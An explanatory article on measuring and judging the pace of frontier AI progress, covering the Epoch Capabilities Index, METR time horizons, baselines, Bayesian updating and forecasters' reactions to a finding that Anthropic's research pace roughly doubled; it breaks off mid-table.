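# Is AI progress on the expected pace? Baselines for judging a frontier lab's speed

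## What is measured, and what it is compared with

The pace of AI progress is how fast AI systems improve on a stated measure of capability over a stated period. Investors, governments and safety researchers watch it most closely at the frontier labs, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. Calling the pace fast or slow means comparing it with another rate, the baseline, so two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same scores if they choose different baselines.

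Suppose a lab releases a much better model three months after its last one. To judge whether that is fast, we need a measure of "better", a past period from which to calculate the usual rate (the reference period), and a group of models to compare it with.

A claim from late 2026 involves all three choices. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Their figure came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figure covered "well specified tasks" and compared Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1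 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models.

The choice of reference period can matter as much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of task that leading models can finish. It found that length doubling every 196 days when the fit starts in 2019, every 131 days when it starts in 2023, and every 89 days when it starts in 2024. A lab whose models double that length every 100 days is moving almost twice as fast as the trend from 2019 but slightly slower than the trend from 2024.

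Most such comparisons track the frontier, which is the best score any model has reached by a given date. A frontier can cover the whole industry or a single lab.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions on history, law, genetics and many other subjects. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose 42.5 points in the first three years and 3.8 points in the next two.

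MMLU scores slowed because the leading models were all close to the test's limit, which researchers call saturation. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in little more than a year. But points on one test can't be converted into points on the other, so a series of separate benchmarks can't give a rate of progress over five years.

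### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to supply that exchange rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, both on one scale, and assume that

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α says how quickly scores climb from near zero to near 100% as capability grows; a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep one. A computer then searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the recorded scores, of which the original paper used 1,324, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch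 AI has since counted 41 benchmarks in the index.

The scale depends on different models having scores on the same benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. GPT-5 scores 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. The dataset has no FrontierMath score for GPT-4 and no GSM8K score for GPT-5, but both models have OTIS Mock AIME scores, so both models and all three benchmarks can be placed on one scale.

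The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score the same, because the formula uses only the difference *C* − *D*. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. So Epoch AI picks the numbers for convenience, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places. A ten-point step is as large at 140 as at 100, and a frontier that gained eight points one year and sixteen the next has doubled its pace. But it makes no sense to call a model at 160 "7% better" than one at 150, because that percentage depends on where zero is set.

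A single score also hides differences between kinds of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software-engineering version. A model's score can also change as new results come in, because Epoch fits all the data jointly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 166 on the general index, a difference as large as the gap Lee reports between the two models. Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model in 2026, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But statistical changes don't widen what the benchmarks cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these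 two models, which were at the top of the index, both fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

### Time horizon

METR expresses its time horizon in hours of skilled human work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, takes about an hour. Speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

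Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one person's hour and another's four hours make two. They then ran each model on each task about eight times and fitted a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the fit gave a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β close to 1 when using natural logarithms. With β equal to 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*, so on a four-hour task they are about one to four, or a chance of about 20%.

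A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents are usually several times quicker on the tasks they complete. The model's even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are also new to the project. On a few jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

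The method runs out of tasks at the top of the scale, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. Timothy Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent speed-up of those months could be a statistical artefact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

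Another dispute is over how well METR's measurements apply to real work, which is messier than its tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work. A constant ratio would not affect the doubling time, so Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this in 2025, when success rates rose about as fast on their messier tasks as on their cleaner ones. However, none of their tasks scored above 8 on their 16-point messiness scale, and they thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

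### Effective compute

Benchmarks and horizons describe what a finished model can do, while effective compute expresses the same improvement as an amount of computation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines the gain between two models as the factor by which a developer using algorithms from the older model's time would have had to increase computation to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the computation, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result, the gain is 2 × 2 = 4. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the algorithmic part "compute multipliers", which is Anthropic's term.

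This lets us ask whether an improvement came from a bigger budget or from better ideas, but it requires a counterfactual that nobody runs. It also requires deciding when two models built by different methods perform equally well. For that, METR's definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so a straight line means growth by the same factor in every period. Horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, measured half a year apart, lie on such a line, although the first half-year added one hour and the third added four. This growth is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Researchers who use METR's chart count doublings, and speak of acceleration only when the line bends upwards.

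The ECI can be plotted on a linear axis. When Epoch launched it, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so "linear" progress on the index and "exponential" progress in task length could describe the same models.

A change in growth rate is easy to miss by eye on a logarithmic chart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and the line looks fairly straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's individual growth rates had not changed much. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

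### Jumps, slopes and acceleration

A hypothetical lab releases a model every quarter. Its first four models score 100, 103, 106 and 109 on a scale like the ECI's, and the fifth scores 115. The scores could continue in at least three ways.

| | 5th model | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 115 | 118 | 121 | 124 |
| Slope change | 115 | 121 | 127 | 133 |
| Continuing acceleration | 115 | 124 | 136 | 151 |

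In a level jump, the lab makes one larger gain, perhaps because it trained one unusually large model, and then goes back to gaining three points a quarter. After a slope change, it keeps gaining six. Under continuing acceleration, every gain is larger than the one before. On the day the fifth model comes out, the rows are identical. A quarter later, neighbouring rows differ by three points, only a little more than the drift in Fable 5.1's published score. Averages can mislead for longer. The lab with the level jump returns to its old pace after a single release, but it gains 15 points over the four quarters after the 109 model, which looks like a pace 25% above the old one.

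The best-known candidate for a slope change dates from 2024, when the industry frontier on the ECI began to rise nearly twice as fast. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, that September, but the fit by Ho and colleagues puts the break in April, so the dates agree only loosely. In simulations without any acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues also allow that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. Cotra fears the scenario in the table's bottom row, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

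### Five baselines

The invented lab's fifth model beat its predecessor by six points in a quarter. The figures below, also made up, compare that gain with five baselines.

| Baseline | Rate for the quarter | Verdict on a gain of six |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's past trend | The frontier across all labs has been rising by 4 points | 1.5 times as fast |
| The lab's own past | Its earlier models gained 3 points each | Twice as fast |
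| Its rivals | Competitors gained 7 points in the same quarter | Slightly slow |
| A prediction from inputs | Growth in computing, spending and staff implies 6 points | As predicted |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | The median forecast was 5, and most lay between 3 and 8 | A little high, within the range |

Which row to use depends on the question. A regulator worried about what the most capable systems can do will care about the industry's trend, and an investor choosing between labs will care about rivals. Comparing a lab's progress with the prediction from its inputs shows whether resources account for the gain. For example, a lab that quadruples its computing power and improves by the predicted amount has sped up without becoming any better at research.

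The rows can also lead to different conclusions on real data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the industry's speed-up that year was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models show no break in trend until late 2025. On that account, Anthropic had then roughly doubled its slope relative to its own past, but it took this step about a year after OpenAI took a similar one.

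Progress is "on trend" when it matches the past rate carried forward, "as expected" when it matches what people predicted, and "fast" only relative to a baseline, which the speaker should name. For example, a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months reaches 16 hours after two years, exactly on trend. Someone who saw it grow from one hour to two, and assumed it would gain another hour every six months, would have expected five hours and been very surprised by 16.

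Progress can also break a trend without surprising anyone, as when a lab announces a far larger training run months ahead and everyone raises their forecasts. In METR's pilot survey, published in August 2025, forecasters said that even a striking milestone, AI systems beating human experts on a set of day-long research-engineering tasks, would hardly change their estimates, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

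## How prior expectations decide what counts as fast

Two people can read the same results from a lab, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether it has sped up, because they began with different expectations. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells each of them how far to move. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The prior is the belief held before seeing the evidence.

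Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab's slope has doubled, and an enthusiast thinks there is a 50% chance. The lab publishes new scores, and both agree that such scores are five times as likely if the slope has doubled. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. The enthusiast's rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or about 83%. A second, independent result of the same strength would take them to about 74% and 96%. Enough evidence would bring their estimates close together, but a lab releases only a few major models a year.

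Forecasters rarely publish a likelihood ratio, but readers can calculate it from the probabilities before and after an update. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The odds rose from 3 to 17 to just under 3 to 7, so the new evidence had a likelihood ratio of a little under 2.4. Evidence about half as strong as that in the invented example was therefore enough to nearly double the probability.

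A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so evidence against one rival may not count against another. Most readers took Anthropic's faster pace as a sign that AI tools were speeding up its research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't instead be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The invented probabilities below show how a doubled slope can change the probabilities of the three explanations.

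| Explanation | Before | Chance of seeing a doubled slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting change | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| AI tools are speeding up research | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Gains from reasoning training arrived late | 20% | 50% | 38% |

Both explanations of a real speed-up become more likely, and they remain equally likely. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence on which their predictions differ. For example, if AI tools are responsible, other labs with similar tools should also be speeding up again, but nostalgebraist points out that the industry frontier has not doubled its pace twice.

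### Surprise and speed

How surprising a result is depends on the forecast as well as the result. Suppose the lab's new scores were 75% likely if the slope has doubled and 15% likely if it hasn't, which keeps the likelihood ratio at five. The sceptic, who put the chance of a doubling at 10%, then gave scores like these a 21% chance, while the enthusiast, who put it at 50%, gave them a 45% chance. The same scores therefore surprise the sceptic more.

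Progress can be both faster than the trend and slower than a forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, recalled finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If those arguments were right, models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, against 210 days historically. Progress was therefore roughly 50% faster than the old trend, but GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of the eight hours forecast as possible.

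Bayes' rule also requires the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, to equal the prior. The sceptic gives the strong scores a 21% chance of appearing, which would raise their estimate from 10% to 36%. In the other 79% of cases, the estimate should drop to about 3%. The weighted average of the two posteriors is exactly 10%. A forecaster who thinks the next release will probably shorten their timelines may be reasoning well, provided that a less likely result would lengthen them by enough. But if they expect to end up with shorter timelines on average, they should shorten them now.

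### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster needs a basis for choosing figures like the 10% and the 50%. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to make a prediction, which later writers call the inside and outside views. Someone taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, while someone taking the outside view first looks at how similar cases turned out.

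Kahneman's favourite illustration was a textbook on decision-making that he helped to write for Israeli schools. The team members guessed they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished its book eight years later.

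Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, collects their results, and works out where in that distribution the new project probably belongs. In 2004 guidance for the British transport ministry, Flyvbjerg's team compared the budgets of past rail projects with their final costs. A planner had to add 40% to the usual estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

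A forecaster taking the inside view of a lab starts from its new data centre, its latest training method and the mood of its staff, while one taking the outside view starts from how often comparable trends have suddenly steepened.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts investigated how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. It measured each leap by the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. *Discontinuous progress investigation* proposes using the frequency of past leaps as a baseline for AI, then revising it with evidence about AI itself.

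*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too messy for the departures to seem remarkable. Nuclear weapons were among the ten largest. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

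These counts are a poor guide to how often leaps occur in ordinary trends, and AI Impacts (2015) warns that the project was not a rigorous estimate of that frequency. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of possible leaps, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). People are more likely to suggest a technology if they remember it leaping, so the sample probably contains too many leaps.

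The study also counted only leaps of ten years or more of progress, while a lab that doubles its pace for a year gains just one extra year. The study is therefore better evidence about sudden jumps than about changes in the rate of progress. Some leaps, though, began a faster trend. Physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, and by 1988 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen from around 30 to around 125 kelvin. Grace thinks this was more a change in the rate of progress than a single jump.

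Even the size of a leap depends on the curve that the observer expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it heads for infinity, here in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. An observer who expects exponential growth finds eight or eleven discontinuities in the warship records, depending on the measure of size, while one who expects the hyperbola finds none.

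The hyperbola was a poor forecast of what came next. By many measures, no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A curve can explain an acceleration well and still forecast badly, and this applies to a steepening curve fitted to AI progress too.

### Two reference classes for one lab

Flyvbjerg's method begins with choosing a reference class, and sometimes several choices are defensible. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a forecaster in mid-2025 who wanted to predict Anthropic's pace over the next year might face it.

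One sensible reference class is Anthropic's own previous years. Its models had improved at a fairly steady rate, even while OpenAI's were speeding up, so this class implies that the same rate would continue. Another is labs that had begun to train reasoning models on a large scale. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI was the clear example and its rate of improvement had roughly doubled, so this class implies that Anthropic's would too.

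If Anthropic had been gaining ten points a year on an index, a forecast based on its own history would be another ten points, and a forecast based on OpenAI's experience would be twenty. A gain of fifteen would exceed the first forecast and fall short of the second.

Each class has a weakness. Anthropic's earlier years came before the change in training that the forecaster is worried about, while OpenAI's break is a single case with an uncertain date. Narrower classes usually have fewer members, but those members resemble the new case more closely. The forecaster can combine the two predictions by giving Anthropic's history a weight of 70% and OpenAI's experience 30%, which produces a forecast of thirteen points. The weights are a judgement, and they are worth publishing so that readers who prefer different weights can redo the calculation.

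### Straight lines and feedback loops

Many of these choices reflect a disagreement about what keeps the trend straight. According to Cotra, each improvement in algorithms used to take more work than the last, but the labs' staff and computing power grew steadily enough to keep the pace roughly constant. A forecaster who expects those conditions to last has good reason to extend the line, and should be wary of predicting a jump whenever a lab announces something big. Greenblatt observed that in 2025 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet no very large jump followed.

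Extrapolating a trend can mislead, because a different process can overtake the one that produced the trend. Passenger liners had grown gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two pilots flew across the Atlantic non-stop at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed for a liner in 1909, but it couldn't go far enough to compete. Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted a similar jump, when intercontinental missiles arrived, by watching the speed of rockets as well as planes. For AI, the corresponding trend to watch is how much of the research AI systems can do themselves.

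Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the expected feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Cotra argues that the gains could compound very rapidly. But such a loop doesn't have to speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

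Suppose each ten-point gain in capability takes twice as much effort as the one before. If every gain also triples the effort available each month, successive gains might take 12 months, then 8, then a little over 5. If every gain multiplies the available effort by only 1.5, the gains take 12 months, then 16, then 21. AI is helping with the research in both cases, but progress slows in the second.

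Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that effort can grow so fast. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and a lab with ten times as much research labour doesn't automatically have ten times as many chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that training a new generation of models can take months. It still finds plausible ways around both limits, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

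Davidson, who works at Forethought, thinks METR's finding counts against the most extreme version of the objection, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled although its training compute was not growing any faster. The finding doesn't rule out a milder version, in which a shortage of computing power stops the acceleration only at several times today's pace. Davidson therefore now considers the early automation of AI research much more likely than before, and runaway acceleration afterwards moderately more likely.

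### Reactions to METR's finding

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Its readers had started with very different expectations. Davidson had expected a smaller effect. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, called the result the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written down its expectations. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had become only slightly shorter. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's work that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November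 at under 4%.

To update the model, they applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. After combining this with several simpler methods, they all now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

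Sorting the futures in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact, but METR said it would not be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Also, when a result falls in the top 4% of a model's predictions, the model may be wrong, and the few futures that match the result may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

Ryan Greenblatt had also expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt discusses a different quantity, the uplift to staff from Anthropic's Mythos model. Greenblatt thought it "very unlikely" that AI help was worth as much as having every employee work at four times the speed.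 Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated an increase in labour productivity of about 1.6 times.

Cotra's rough model converts between the two quantities. It treats labour and computing power as equally important to research, so a labour uplift of 1.6 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of its square root, about 1.26. Overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI tools don't change, so it speeds up by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.18. This is at the lower end of the range Mowshowitz reports, so the second-hand forecast is consistent with the first-hand estimate. A labour uplift of four would make overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly the speed-up that Greenblatt had called very unlikely for Mythos and that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report, which also covered later models.

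Greenblatt had also said that if a fourfold uplift were real, the median estimate for the arrival of fully automated coding would fall from four years away to perhaps 1.3 years. Stating such an update in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, was not surprised by METR's findings and made only minor updates, saying the major ones had "already" happened. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since someone who was 90% sure that the slope had doubled would rise to only 98% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of five. Mowshowitz also cites figures that were public before METR's report. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanied the model) had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz says that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raised a previous estimate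 of about 1.7 to about 1.9. A reader who had already accepted the 1.7 estimate had much less to learn from METR's headline figure.

A claim to have expected something is hard to check after it has happened. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later asked the students to recall those estimates. For events they believed had occurred, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It could not have affected the AI Futures Project's forecast, which was made in August, before the outcome was known. To compare Mowshowitz's foresight with the project's, a reader would need a probability that Mowshowitz recorded before November.

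Mowshowitz goes further, saying that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier. That is too strong, because the sceptic with the 10% prior should expect a jump to 36% about one time in five and has made no error when it happens. Repeated large surprises in the same direction would be better evidence of a faulty prior.

A prior can also affect how someone draws the trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expected a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a moderate acceleration as staff began to use it. After adding that jump to METR's chart, dprkay found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts METR's case that a jump alone can't explain the data. The fit shows that the scores are compatible with a jump followed by a smaller slope change, but it isn't evidence for the jump, which dprkay assumed.

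Outsiders also have trouble choosing a likelihood ratio, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They have to estimate how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if the pace had not doubled. METR's judgement is valuable because METR saw far more evidence than outsiders did, but it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

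Later in November, OpenAI published data on its own research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that these data should make readers less confident in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI than in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI tools had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a lab with models almost as good should also have made a large gain, unless it used its models in an entirely different way.

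## Industry trend lines in benchmark scores and task length

Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026 bear out nostalgebraist's point about the industry: its frontier steepened in 2024 and shows no second bend.

### The 2024 break in the capability index

Epoch AI first measured the change with scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, its researchers kept the 17 that had set a new record. They fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for it. In the best fit, frontier scores rose 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

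These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only seventeen data points. When the researchers resampled the data at random and refitted the lines, 90% of the earlier slopes fell between 6 and 11 points a year, and 90% of the later ones between 13 and 18. The speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. Comparing a two-slope fit with a single-slope fit gave a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of two slopes. A Bayes factor multiplies the prior odds, so a 10% prior probability of a break would rise to about 39%. The comparison didn't include a smooth curve, which might have fitted just as well.

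Epoch AI revisited the question using scores downloaded on 1 September 2026, this time with separate trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. The line for the ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

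Because these lines don't have to meet, they can show a level jump, which the first analysis ruled out by joining its lines. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the non-reasoning line had continued to June 2026, it would have been about 18 points below the reasoning line, with the steeper slope accounting for more than 13 of those points. Reasoning models therefore brought both a level jump and a slope change, and the slope change has added more to the gap.

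The labels are weaker evidence about causes than they seem. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the labels also separate earlier models from later ones. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Comparing the two lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

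### How the line did in 2026

o1-mini scored 136.64, and Fable 5 came out 1.74 years later. At 14 points a year, the frontier should have gained about 24 points in that time and reached 161. At 6 points a year, it would have gained about 10 and reached 147. Fable 5 scored 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the old rate is far too low.

The close match with 161 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch included Fable 5 when fitting the line. Epoch's first estimate is a fairer check because it used no scores from 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025 and now scores 153.1. Adding 15.5 points a year for the 203 days until Fable 5's release gives about 161.7, less than a point below the actual score.

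No model in the September download, which runs to 13 August, beat Fable 5. By then the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above Fable 5's record. The wait for a new record was not unusually long, since o1's record of December 2024 stood for three and a half months. But a short-term rate depends a lot on when the measurement stops. The frontier rose at 15 points a year if measured from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5 in June, and at 11 points a year if measured to 13 August.

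Jaeho Lee's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra is more recent. The trend line passed 166 in late September and reached 168.8 on 3 December, when Epoch's 90% range for a new record-setter was 165.2 to 175.0. Refitting the index can move a score by a point or two, so 166 is compatible with the old trend or a slightly slower one. It doesn't support the idea that the whole industry has sped up again.

### Eight curves and four measures

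Fitting two lines assumes that the pace changed once and then stayed constant. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers compared that pattern with seven others:

| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant throughout |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump, then a new constant pace |
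| A line with at most one break, at whatever date fits best | Constant, or constant on each side of the break |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a rate that depends on the fitted power |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

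They tried all eight on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers tested each curve on scores they had not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, which gave them only a handful of points. They then used each curve to predict scores over the next six months and calculated its typical error. They added one more model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the data, and chose the curve with the lowest average error. This method, called expanding-window validation, imitates real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier data.

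They also checked whether the winning curve depended on one or two models. They left out each observation in turn and recorded any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials. They repeated the test with four ways of preparing the data, partly because a lab that releases models more often can appear to be improving faster. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress had accelerated on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Across the three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models on that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. However, the WeirdML data begin only about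 a year before reasoning models arrived, so the test could easily have missed a change of slope.

Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the winner. An invented example shows why. Suppose a frontier gains 6 points a year for 18 months and 14 a year after that. The quadratic 4*t* + 2*t*², where *t* is the time in years, produces nearly the same scores:

| Years since the start | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
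|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 3 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 23 | 30 | 37 | 58 |
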